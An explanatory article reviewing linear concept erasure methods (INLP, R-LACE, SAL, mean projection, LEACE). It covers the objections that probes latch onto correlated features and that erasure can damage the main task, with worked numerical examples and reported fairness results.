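# Criticisms of Linear Concept Erasure: Nonlinear Recovery, Unreliable Probes and Competing Methods

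## What linear concept erasure promises

Linear concept erasure is a family of methods for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes internally. The methods apply simple linear algebra to a trained network's vectors, without retraining the whole network. They aim only to edit the vectors so that no linear classifier should be able to predict the erased property. Shauli Ravfogel, then a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, developed two of the best-known methods with coauthors, INLP in 2020 and R-LACE in 2022. *MUtE* (2026), a paper on erasure, still names both among the main linear methods, together with LEACE, a 2023 successor that replaces their search procedures with a formula. Other researchers have objected that the classifiers guiding the erasure may pick out the wrong features, that simpler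 methods erase the concept with less damage, and that nonlinear classifiers can still recover it.

### Representations, probes and the reasons to erase

When a network processes an input, such as a short biography, each layer produces a list of numbers called the input's representation at that layer. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Later layers use the representation to compute the network's answer. The main task is making the prediction that users want from the network, such as the profession of the person in the biography.

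Representations usually contain a lot of information that the main task does not need. To find out what they contain, researchers train a second, small classifier, called a probe, to predict a labelled property (the concept) from the representations alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If it predicts gender accurately for new biographies, the representations contain gender information in an easily extracted form.

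Fairness is the most obvious reason to erase a concept, since a system that screens job applicants should not condition on their gender or race. Erasure can also help test whether a network uses a concept, because a successful probe shows only that the information is available. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing the concept and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. They tried this with INLP on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Erasing information about where phrases begin did not change word-prediction accuracy, although a linear probe could predict phrase beginnings 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing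 the more common label. More recently, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, applied linear erasure to document representations to improve search and comparison, since the similarity of these representations can reflect a shared source or language as well as shared content.

### What counts as erased

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), the INLP paper, defines successful erasure for a set of representations x₁, …, xₘ with concept labels z₁, …, zₘ, relative to a class H of classifiers. The representations guard the concept against H if no classifier in H predicts the labels from them more accurately than always guessing the most common label. Linear guardedness is the special case in which H is the set of all linear classifiers. An eraser is a function g, applied to every representation, whose outputs guard the concept. A function that maps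 every input to zero would meet this definition, so the paper also requires g to disturb the main task as little as possible.

An invented dataset of six points illustrates this. Each point is a representation with two features, profession and gender, in that order. The gender-positive points are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Flipping both signs gives the gender-negative points, (−1, −1), (−1, −2) and (1, −3). The main task is to predict the sign of the profession feature.

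Always guessing the same gender is right for three of the six points. Guessing from the sign of the second feature is right for all six, so these representations do not guard gender. The sign of the first feature also gives some information about gender, because it is positive for two of the three gender-positive points and negative for two of the three gender-negative points. Guessing gender from profession is therefore right for four of the six points.

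### INLP, step by step

INLP stands for Iterative Nullspace Projection. It begins by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. For a concept with two values, training yields a vector of weights w and a threshold, and the classifier's output depends on a representation x only through the weighted sum wᵀx. INLP then deletes exactly that component. It multiplies every representation by the matrix

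P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw),

where I is the identity matrix. The product Px is x minus its part along w. Multiplying out gives wᵀPx = wᵀx − wᵀx = 0 for every x, so the classifier now gives the same answer for every input and is useless. The vectors for which the weighted sum is zero make up the nullspace of w, hence the name. This projection is also gentle, in the sense that it moves each point to the nearest point of the nullspace, and two points with the same component along w stay exactly as far apart as they were.

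One deletion is rarely enough, because a new classifier trained on the projected points can often find another direction that predicts the concept. INLP therefore keeps training new classifiers on the projected data and deleting their directions until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues stopped once the latest classifier came within one percentage point of that baseline on held-out data. Under standard training conditions, each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so the deletions do not interfere with each other, and n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

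Many lines separate the two genders in the six-point example. Suppose the first classifier uses only the second feature, with w = (0, 1). The projection sets that feature to zero, which leaves the gender-positive points at (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the gender-negative points at (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A new classifier can still get four of the six right from the first feature, better than the three expected from guessing, so INLP continues. The next round removes the first feature and moves all six points to the origin, which guards gender but also erases profession.

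Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is seldom that complete, but INLP does need many rounds. On GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues began with a linear classifier that separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, and 35 rounds reduced its accuracy to 49.3%. Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand: accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, but 80.7% after removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues took this as a sign that gender is spread over dozens or even hundreds of directions.

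*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) explains the many rounds differently. INLP mostly uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the widest gap between two groups. The position of that gap depends almost entirely on the points at the edges of the groups. Deleting the direction of the gap closes it at the edges, but the bulk of the two groups can remain well apart.

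### Using INLP in a classifier

A typical classifier has an encoder, which computes the representation, and a final linear layer, which turns the representation into scores for the possible answers. For fair classification, "Null It Out" recommends training the whole network on the main task, freezing the encoder, running INLP on its outputs, and then refitting the final layer on the resulting representations so that it can make the best use of the information that remains.

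The paper also refines the method, because guardedness over a whole dataset does not guarantee guardedness within each part of it. Even if no linear classifier can tell men from women across all biographies, one may still be able to do so among the nurses. In each round, the refined version picks one main-task class at random and trains the gender classifier only on examples from that class.

This makes a large difference on the six points. The three with a positive first feature, (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −3), share a profession, so only the second feature can separate them by gender. INLP deletes that feature, which moves all three points to (1, 0), and no classifier can tell them apart. The same happens in the other class. The procedure can stop there without harming the main task, though anyone who knows the profession can still guess gender correctly for four of the six points.

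That remaining leak is unavoidable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a binary concept and a binary main task are associated, representations cannot be linearly guarded both over the whole dataset and within each main-task class unless they lose all linear information about the main task. The proof defines guardedness by expected loss instead of accuracy. A user of linear erasure therefore has to decide which protection matters more.

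The INLP paper's main real-world test applied the refined version to 393,423 short biographies from the web, with 28 professions to predict. It measured bias by the TPR gap, the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises true members of a profession, combined over professions as a root mean square. With BERT representations, 300 rounds of INLP reduced profession accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2% and the TPR gap from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470. With simple word counts in place of BERT, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1% and the gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran these experiments and got nearly identical numbers.

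INLP roughly halved the true positive rate (TPR) gap for BERT but lowered accuracy by almost six points. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how strongly the concept is correlated with the main task. A controlled experiment on predicting the sentiment of tweets varied the share of African American English among the positive tweets. At 50%, INLP reduced the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. At 80%, it reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

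### R-LACE

Ravfogel later recalled that R-LACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal. INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification, because removing the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the best way to hide that concept.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore set the problem up as a game between two players. One chooses a projection P that deletes k dimensions, and the other chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor of the concept. With ℓ for the prediction loss and f for the function that turns a weighted sum into a prediction, the game is

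min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(zₙ, f(θᵀPxₙ)).

In R-LACE, the predictor is trained to minimize the loss and the projection is chosen to maximize it. INLP chooses each deletion based on the best predictor before that deletion, whereas R-LACE chooses its projection based on how well a predictor could do afterwards.

The game has an exact solution for some losses, and INLP finds it for one family of them, which includes partial least squares regression. For ordinary linear regression, INLP can remove more dimensions than necessary. Classification has no known closed-form solution. It is difficult because the set of allowed projections is not convex, meaning that the average of two projections is generally not a projection. R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) enlarges the set to include such averages. It then alternates between small improvements to θ and to P, and finally converts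 P back into a true projection.

On the GloVe vectors, deleting a single dimension reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20. This undercuts the earlier idea that gender must occupy many directions. Results on the biographies were similar. The table shows results for frozen BERT representations compressed to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

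| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers with almost no loss of performance on the main task, but the gap in true positive rates between genders fell by only a quarter. "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure", which introduced the method, concluded that the link between predicting gender and treating the genders unequally is not clear-cut.

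### The case for staying linear

One reason to block only linear classifiers is that the target is exact and easy to check, by training a new linear classifier on the erased representations and seeing whether it beats the majority guess. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the encoder against a classifier that predicts the concept, and it can appear to succeed when it has failed. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT this way for the R-LACE paper, the adversarial classifiers ended up close to random guessing, but newly trained ones recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

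Projections are also easy to inspect. In the word-count version of the biography experiment, one can apply the projection to the classifier's weights and list the words whose influence changed most. The top words were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", though some words further down had no obvious connection to gender.

The strongest argument for linear erasure is based on how networks use representations. The final layer of a classifier computes each score as a weighted sum, so if no weighted sum helps to predict gender, no individual score does either. Similarly, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that a neuron inside the network can pick up a feature from the previous layer in a single step only if the feature is represented linearly. *LEACE* (2023) cites evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, and suggests that erasure may therefore not need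 nonlinear methods.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) later proved that the final-layer argument holds, for a simplified family of linear models, when the concept and the main task both have two values. With more classes the argument can fail, because picking the class with the highest score is not a linear operation. For example, four clusters of points might lie one in each quadrant of a plane, with the genders alternating like the colours on a chessboard. A linear model that outputs gender probabilities can do no better than predict the overall proportion of each gender. But a four-class classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the gender. The proof does not cover the biography task, which has 28 professions.

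The INLP and R-LACE papers warn that nonlinear classifiers can recover the concept, and the R-LACE paper advises passing erased representations only to linear classifiers.

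## The objection that a probe is the wrong guide to a concept

INLP deletes the direction its classifier uses to predict the concept. Deleting that direction is right only if the classifier relies on the concept itself and not on features correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to rely on both, even under conditions chosen to favour it.

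Kumar and colleagues define a concept feature causally, as a component of the representation that changes when someone changes the concept in the input, for example by swapping "he" for "she" in a biography. For simplicity, they treat all other components as main-task features. In their view, good erasure removes the concept features and leaves the main-task features alone. If it can't fully do both, they would rather leave some of the concept behind than damage the main task. Linear guardedness instead requires that no features linearly predict the concept. The two goals conflict when the concept and the main task are correlated, because main-task features then help to predict the concept.

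### Why the probe uses the wrong features

Earlier researchers had pointed out that a probe will use correlated features if they make it more accurate. The central lemma of the 2022 paper is stronger: a probe will use them even when its accuracy is already perfect without them. The lemma has four assumptions:

- The representation is fixed and splits cleanly into main-task features z_m and concept features z_p.
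- A linear classifier that uses only the concept features can separate the two concept values perfectly.
- The probe is a max-margin classifier, and its boundary passes through the origin.
- Among the points closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only z_p (the "clean" probe), the main-task features also separate the two concept values.

A boundary's margin is its distance to the nearest training point. When many boundaries separate the data perfectly, max-margin training picks the one with the largest margin. Support vector machines do this by design, and logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training runs long enough.

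The proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the main-task features. Let w_p be the clean probe's weights, scaled so that the nearest points score +1 or −1, and let ε be a direction of length 1 along which the main-task features separate those points. Tilting by an angle φ gives the score

cos φ (w_p · z_p) + sin φ ‖w_p‖ (ε · z_m).

Tilting the probe does not change the length of its weight vector, so a higher score in the correct direction means a greater distance from the boundary. For the nearest points, the first term shrinks from 1 to cos φ, a loss of about φ²/2 when φ is small, while the second term adds a larger amount, proportional to φ. All other points started further away, so a small enough tilt cannot bring them inside the old margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so max-margin training will not produce the clean probe.

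The six-point example meets these conditions. The clean gender probe is w = (0, 1), and the two points nearest its boundary are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at a distance of 1. Profession has the same sign as gender at both points, which is enough to make tilting the probe toward profession increase the margin. The max-margin probe is w = (0.5, 0.5), which gives profession and gender equal weight and has a margin of 1.41. Profession has the opposite sign from gender at (−1, 3), but the gender feature there is large enough to compensate.

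### What a tilted probe does to erasure

A second theorem follows the tilted probe through INLP. If ŵ = (ŵ_m, ŵ_p) is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the first projection turns the main-task features into

z_m − (ŵ_m · z_m + ŵ_p · z_p) ŵ_m.

The new main-task features depend on z_p, so the projection has mixed the concept into them. Later projections can only remove more directions, so they cannot undo the mixing.

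With w = (0.5, 0.5), the projection replaces the profession feature with half the difference between the profession and gender features. It sends (1, 2) to (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, −3) to (2, −2). These two people have the same profession but different genders, and the projection reverses the sign of the profession feature only for the first person. A classifier that predicts profession from the first feature gave them the same label before the projection and gives them different labels afterwards. It now classifies two of the six points correctly and two incorrectly, and the other two lie exactly on its boundary. Refitting the classifier raises the number correct to at most four. A new probe can still predict gender for five of the six points, so INLP projects a second time, which reduces every point to zero.

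By the theorem, each step also shortens the representations, as long as the new direction is not a combination of earlier ones and the representations have some component along it. Enough steps can therefore destroy all the information in them. This is less damaging than it sounds, because INLP stops when no linear classifier beats the majority guess. In the six-point example, the representations end at zero even if the first probe is clean. When Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on real data, the representations got shorter but did not reach zero, probably because they also contained features unrelated to the concept.

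A third theorem extends the objection to adversarial training. It concerns a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder, trained to support the main task while making the concept hard for a probe to predict. One version of the layer passes on only main-task features, and another mixes in a little of the concept. By the same tilting argument, the mixed version can have a larger margin on the main task. Both versions put every training example on the correct side of the main-task boundary, so their outputs have the same signs. A probe that takes only those outputs as input is therefore equally accurate in both cases, and its accuracy cannot be used to tell which version still contains the concept. Under further assumptions about the points nearest the boundaries, the mixed version also does better on the combined training objective.

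The conditions do not always hold. In the six-point example, all six points are equally close to the clean profession boundary, and the gender feature does not separate them by profession. A max-margin profession classifier trained on these points therefore does not use the gender feature, even though the same points mislead the gender probe.

### Tests on classifiers that never used the concept

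Real training rarely satisfies such neat assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without them, on three real datasets and one synthetic one.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race, estimated from wording and location |
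| Synthetic-Text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

The real datasets used representations from RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, and the synthetic one used sums of GloVe word vectors. For each dataset, the experimenters varied κ, the share of examples on which the main-task label and the concept label agree. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated, and 1 means they always agree.

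Each main-task classifier was trained only on examples with the same concept value, such as sentences without negation, so it could not have learned to rely on the concept. The experimenters then froze the classifier and ran INLP, training its probes on data with a chosen κ. Perfect erasure would have left the classifier's predictions unchanged.

With INLP, accuracy on MultiNLI fell to the level of random guessing for every κ above 0.5, and accuracy on both Twitter datasets fell below 60% for the same values. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, and it fell faster when κ was higher.

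Stopping INLP early avoids the collapse but can leave the classifier worse than before. On the synthetic data, the experimenters lengthened or shortened texts and measured the change in the predicted probability of a number word. At κ = 0.8, when main-task accuracy first dropped, that probability changed by about 25%. As the mixing argument implies, INLP had made the classifier depend on length, which it had not used before.

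Such direct edits are seldom possible on real text, so the paper proposes a substitute, the spuriousness score:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc*(S_min)|.

S_min is the set of examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words. Acc_f is the accuracy of the classifier under test on this set, and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier gets 90% of these examples right and the tested one gets 45%, the score is 0.5. On the synthetic data, the score correlated strongly with the effect of direct edits (0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise). But the score does not separate reliance on the concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random doesn't use the concept, yet it scores 0.44 if the clean classifier is 90% accurate.

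By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the Twitter datasets. It also raised the score of classifiers that initially did not rely on the concept.

### How far the results count against INLP

Freezing the classifier makes the test harsher than ordinary use, in which users refit the final layer after erasure. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues refitted the classifier after every projection. The damage was milder, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% on all three reported datasets when κ was above 0.8. In the synthetic data at κ = 0.8, early stopping still increased the dependence on length by about 10%, compared with 25% when the classifier was frozen.

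Kumar and colleagues did not test INLP's refinement, which trains each probe within a single main-task class. This refinement answers the objection directly, because the main-task label cannot vary with the concept inside one class. In the six-point example, a max-margin probe trained on (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, −3) points along (0, 1), the correct direction. This requires a probe with an adjustable threshold. If the boundary must pass through the origin, as the lemma assumes, the same three points give the tilted probe, (0.5, 0.5), again. Kumar and colleagues evidently trust the idea, since they train on a single main-task class to get the clean probes they score others against.

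The refinement does not resolve the problem in practice. Ravfogel and colleagues used it along with refitting in an experiment on tweets, and accuracy still fell steeply when dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated. Some of that loss is legitimate, because the original classifier could use the correlation. But accuracy ended well below that of a classifier trained on balanced data, which had no correlation to use, so INLP probably removed some information about sentiment as well.

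The collapse on MultiNLI also has an explanation largely unrelated to the choice of probe. At κ = 0.5, probes could not predict the concept from the clean classifiers' representations, so these contained little or no linear information about it. At higher κ, the main-task features alone predict the concept better than chance, so guarding the concept over the whole dataset requires removing that information too. The theorem by He and colleagues implies that this removes all linear information about the main task, because these representations already guard the concept within each class. Any method that fully achieved INLP's original goal would therefore have failed this test. The result is stronger evidence against whole-dataset guardedness as a goal for correlated data than against INLP's way of pursuing it.

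In a brief reply to the paper, Ravfogel granted that one can construct cases where INLP finds a subspace substantially different from the true one, and said that he and his coauthors had already acknowledged that their methods are correlational, not causal. He maintained that the methods are "effective in practice" and that there are ways to check how robust the recovered subspace is. The biography results partly support him, but they are weaker evidence for settings where the concept and the main task are strongly correlated, which is where the objection applies.

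Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method guided by a probe will fail in similar ways, but they tested only INLP and adversarial training, not R-LACE. They recommend checking any eraser on a clean classifier first. As alternatives, they suggest training on pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, or applying fairness constraints to the predictions instead of the representation. The first alternative depends on varied, well-made pairs.

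### Amnesic probing and its later tests

The objection is more serious for amnesic probing, where researchers infer that a network uses a concept if erasing it harms the network's performance. INLP harmed the clean classifiers even though they did not use the concept, so this inference would have been wrong for every one of them.

The usual control, which compares INLP with random deletions, accounts only for the general effect of losing dimensions. It does not detect this error, because INLP selectively removes main-task features that are correlated with the concept, and random deletions would usually harm the task less. The comparison would then seem to confirm the false conclusion.

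Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured this side effect in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, using BERT on a grammar task that required choosing between "lock" and "locks" after a phrase like "the boy with the keys". The erasers targeted the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). The researchers left the natural correlation between the two properties in the data that guided the erasers. They then evaluated the results with separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent.

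Canby and colleagues scored completeness, meaning how close the probe's prediction of the target came to an even split, and selectivity, meaning how little the prediction of a correlated property changed. In BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and R-LACE scored 0.30 and 0.78. Both methods therefore did moderate damage to the correlated property, but they fell further short in removing the target. AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to push a representation towards the opposite value instead of deleting the information, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues concluded that the main weakness lies in erasure, not in causal probing as a whole. They also caution that the low completeness scores may be unreliable. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, so their probes had not been trained on anything like an erased representation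 and may have responded erratically.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the original amnesic experiments on BERT for three grammatical properties. It compares INLP with LEACE and with mean projection, which deletes the differences between class averages. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the accuracy after the same number of random deletions in brackets. Accuracy without any deletion is 94.1%.

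| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.1% (12.3%) | 12.3% (56.5%) | 61.9% (89.7%) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the repeated experiment, random deletion did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties, so the control gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. INLP had needed more rounds than in the original study, making 779 and 765 deletions. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so deleting that many random directions leaves almost nothing. Mean projection and LEACE needed only 41 and 45 deletions for the same properties and passed the control each time.

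Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model after erasure, to see whether this would restore its accuracy. With mean projection and LEACE, accuracy rose to almost 97% for all three properties. With INLP, it reached only 87% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had destroyed other information too.

Better erasers thus solve one problem with amnesic probing, the loss of unrelated information, but not the problem of correlated features. Mean projection and LEACE also delete every feature that is linearly associated with the labels, including features that merely accompany the property. Random deletions seldom remove such a feature, and restoring the labels can partly make up for its absence, so neither control would reliably reveal that it had been deleted. Detecting this requires data in which the property and the features correlated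 with it vary independently, like the data on which Canby and colleagues trained their judging probes.

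## Spectral Attribute Removal and other one-step linear methods

INLP and R-LACE train predictors to find the directions they delete. Other linear erasers compute the directions in a single step from averages of the data. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced one of them, Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, and argued that it is much faster than INLP and does less harm to the main task.

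### How SAL works

SAL measures how strongly the features of the representation vary together with the concept. Take representations x₁, …, xₙ and concept labels z₁, …, zₙ, written as vectors, and subtract the average from each set. The cross-covariance matrix is

Ω = (1/n) Σ xᵢzᵢᵀ.

Each entry of Ω is the covariance of one feature with one component of the label. SAL then uses the singular value decomposition to factor Ω as USVᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the representation space. The first is the direction along which the representations covary most with the concept, and each later one is the strongest direction perpendicular to all those before it. The diagonal entries of S, called singular values, give the strengths.

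Most uses of this decomposition keep the strongest directions and discard the rest. SAL does the opposite. It deletes the first k columns, collected in a matrix Uₖ, by mapping each x to

(I − UₖUₖᵀ)x.

The rank of Ω, which is the number of independent directions that covary with the concept, sets an upper limit on k.

In the six-point example, let gender be +1 or −1. The averages are zero, and the gender-negative points are the gender-positive points with their signs flipped, so the covariance with gender is the average of (1, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which is (1/3, 2). SAL therefore deletes the direction (1, 6). This moves (1, 1) to (0.81, −0.14), (1, 2) to (0.65, −0.11) and (−1, 3) to (−1.46, 0.24), and moves the other three points to the negatives of these. Every profession feature keeps its sign, so the original profession classifier still gets all six points right. The same classifier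 got only two right after one INLP projection with a max-margin probe.

### SAL against INLP

On the GloVe word vectors, deleting two directions with SAL reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 100% to 50.2%. The vectors remained about as good at matching human judgements of word similarity. Shao and colleagues then repeated the two fairness experiments from the INLP paper, with these results:

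| Dataset | No erasure | INLP | SAL, 2 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, 50% | 76%, gap 0.14 | 76%, gap 0.12 | 76%, gap 0.11 |
| Tweets, 60% | 75%, gap 0.22 | 75%, gap 0.19 | 75%, gap 0.09 |
| Tweets, 70% | 74%, gap 0.31 | 74%, gap 0.26 | 74%, gap 0.11 |
| Tweets, 80% | 72%, gap 0.40 | 52%, gap 0.01 | 72%, gap 0.18 |
| Biographies, word vectors | 75%, gap 0.20 | 71%, gap 0.09 | 76%, gap 0.12 |
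| Biographies, BERT | 80%, gap 0.21 | 69%, gap 0.06 | 78%, gap 0.09 |

The first number is main-task accuracy and the second is the TPR gap. For tweets, the percentage in the first column is the share of positive training examples written in African American English.

SAL is clearly better on the first three rows. On the fourth, INLP's tiny gap means little, because 52% accuracy is close to guessing and a classifier that guesses treats both groups alike. In INLP's own paper, accuracy in this setting fell only to 67%. Some of the disagreement may come from the test sets, since Shao and colleagues balanced theirs for both sentiment and dialect. INLP lost a lot of accuracy in both tests.

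On the biographies, INLP ends with a smaller gap than SAL but lower accuracy. INLP can stop after fewer rounds, so a fairer comparison would match the two methods at the same gap. The original INLP experiment, which comes closer to this, cut the gap for BERT by 48% and lowered accuracy by almost six points. SAL cut the gap by 57% and lowered accuracy by two points. The experiments used different samples of the biographies, but the comparison still favours SAL.

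SAL is much faster than INLP. Learning the projection took SAL 0.37 seconds and INLP 100 minutes for tweets, and 0.35 seconds and 35 minutes for BERT biographies. SAL also needs fewer concept labels, which helps because data on race or gender can be expensive or illegal to collect. With dialect labels for only 5,000 of 100,000 training tweets, SAL lost at most one point of sentiment accuracy, while INLP's accuracy fell to between 57% and 59%. The University of Edinburgh's *Erasure of Information from Neural Representations* describes a later variant for data where the match between labels and representations is unknown. The variant starts from the overall share of each group, then alternates between assigning labels to representations and recomputing the projection.

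Erasure disrupts real classifiers more than the one in the six-point example. Shao and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the original representations often stops working after either method, so they refitted it. For cases where refitting is impossible, they tested mixing the projected representation with the original. As the share of the projected version rose above 40%, profession accuracy fell much more sharply with INLP than with SAL. Such a mixture is generally reversible, however, so it does not protect against someone who wants to recover the concept.

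### Why SAL needed two deletions

On GloVe, deleting SAL's first direction did not reduce gender accuracy, and the entire drop came with the second. This is strange, because a binary concept should need only one deletion. The SAL experiments encoded each label as (1, 0) or (0, 1). When one component rises, the other falls by the same amount, so the two columns of Ω are negatives of each other. Ω therefore has rank one and gives SAL no second direction to delete.

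This probably happened because the experiments did not subtract the average. Without that step, the columns of Ω are the average vectors of the two groups, scaled by group size. If all the word vectors share a large component, it dominates both columns and becomes the first direction, even though it is unrelated to gender. The difference between the groups becomes the second direction.

Shifting the six points ten units along the profession axis reproduces the problem. The group averages become (10.33, 2) and (9.67, −2), and the strongest direction is almost exactly the profession axis. Deleting that direction destroys the profession information and leaves gender perfectly predictable. Deleting the second direction as well leaves no information at all. Centring the data first avoids both errors.

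### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah and colleagues argued that INLP needs many rounds because it relies on the points at the edges of the two groups. Their alternative, mean projection, uses all the points to compute each group's average representation, μ₊ and μ₋. It then deletes the direction μ₊ − μ₋, which makes the two averages equal. For a concept with k values, it deletes k − 1 directions. In the six-point example, the difference is (2/3, 4), which is again the direction (1, 6).

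One such projection was enough in the gender experiments of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, whereas INLP needed 10 to 15. On BERT biographies, mean projection gave 75.2% profession accuracy and a TPR gap of 0.083, compared with 74.7% and 0.065 for INLP. Mean projection also kept each word's neighbours more stable than INLP did.

INLP did better on some other tests. For example, it raised the correlation between GloVe similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvement by adding random deletions after mean projection. INLP's gain therefore came from deleting many directions and had little to do with gender. This side effect may be useful in a word-similarity system, but it confounds an experiment meant to isolate the effect of one concept.

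### Why equal averages are enough

Neither SAL nor mean projection came with a proof of linear guardedness. The *LEACE* paper supplied one, using a definition based on loss instead of accuracy. Under this definition, representations x linearly guard a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor b + Ax has a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores x. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

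By the central theorem, representations linearly guard a concept exactly when every concept class has the same average representation, or equivalently, when Ω = 0.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for class z is b + Aμ_z, where μ_z is the average representation of that class. If every class has the same average representation μ, the average prediction is b + Aμ for every class. A predictor that always outputs b + Aμ therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

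The other half is easiest to see for a binary concept and cross-entropy loss. At the best constant predictor, where the weights are zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is minus the covariance between x and z. If any covariance remains, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so the representations did not guard the concept.

A linear eraser P therefore achieves guardedness exactly when PΩ = 0. An appendix to the *LEACE* paper applies this condition to the earlier methods. Mean projection meets it because it makes the class averages equal. SAL meets it if k equals the rank of Ω. For a binary concept written as a single number, the two methods are identical.

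Despite this guarantee, a linear classifier can still guess gender more accurately than chance. After SAL, the six points lie on a line through the origin. Up to scale, the gender-positive points are at 5, 4 and −9, and the gender-negative points are at −5, −4 and 9. Both groups average zero, but guessing gender from the sign is right for four of the six. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whereas a convex loss penalises the two distant mistakes enough to cancel the gain from the four correct guesses.

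Haghighatkhah and colleagues also noticed that a few outliers can pull a group's average away from most of its members. They proposed a second method that replaces the average with the Tukey median, a point chosen so that every straight cut through it leaves many members on each side. This guarantees a minimum number of classification errors after one projection, but the Tukey median is too slow to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

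SAL's protection fails more seriously within each profession. The three points with a positive profession feature are now at 5 and 4 (gender-positive) and 9 (gender-negative), so a threshold at 7 separates the genders perfectly. SAL has hidden gender across the dataset, in the sense of expected loss, but left it fully recoverable among people in the same profession. He and colleagues proved that the conflict between these two goals is unavoidable, and the refined version of INLP makes the opposite choice. Because the TPR gap compares people within a profession, the remaining gender information helps explain why one-step methods reduce the gap without closing it.

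### Making the smallest change

Many matrices satisfy PΩ = 0, including the one that maps everything to zero. LEACE, short for Least-Squares Concept Erasure, picks the one that moves the representations least, as measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated, and W⁺ reverses this. Q projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after the rescaling. LEACE thus finds the concept's part of x in the rescaled space, converts it back and subtracts it.

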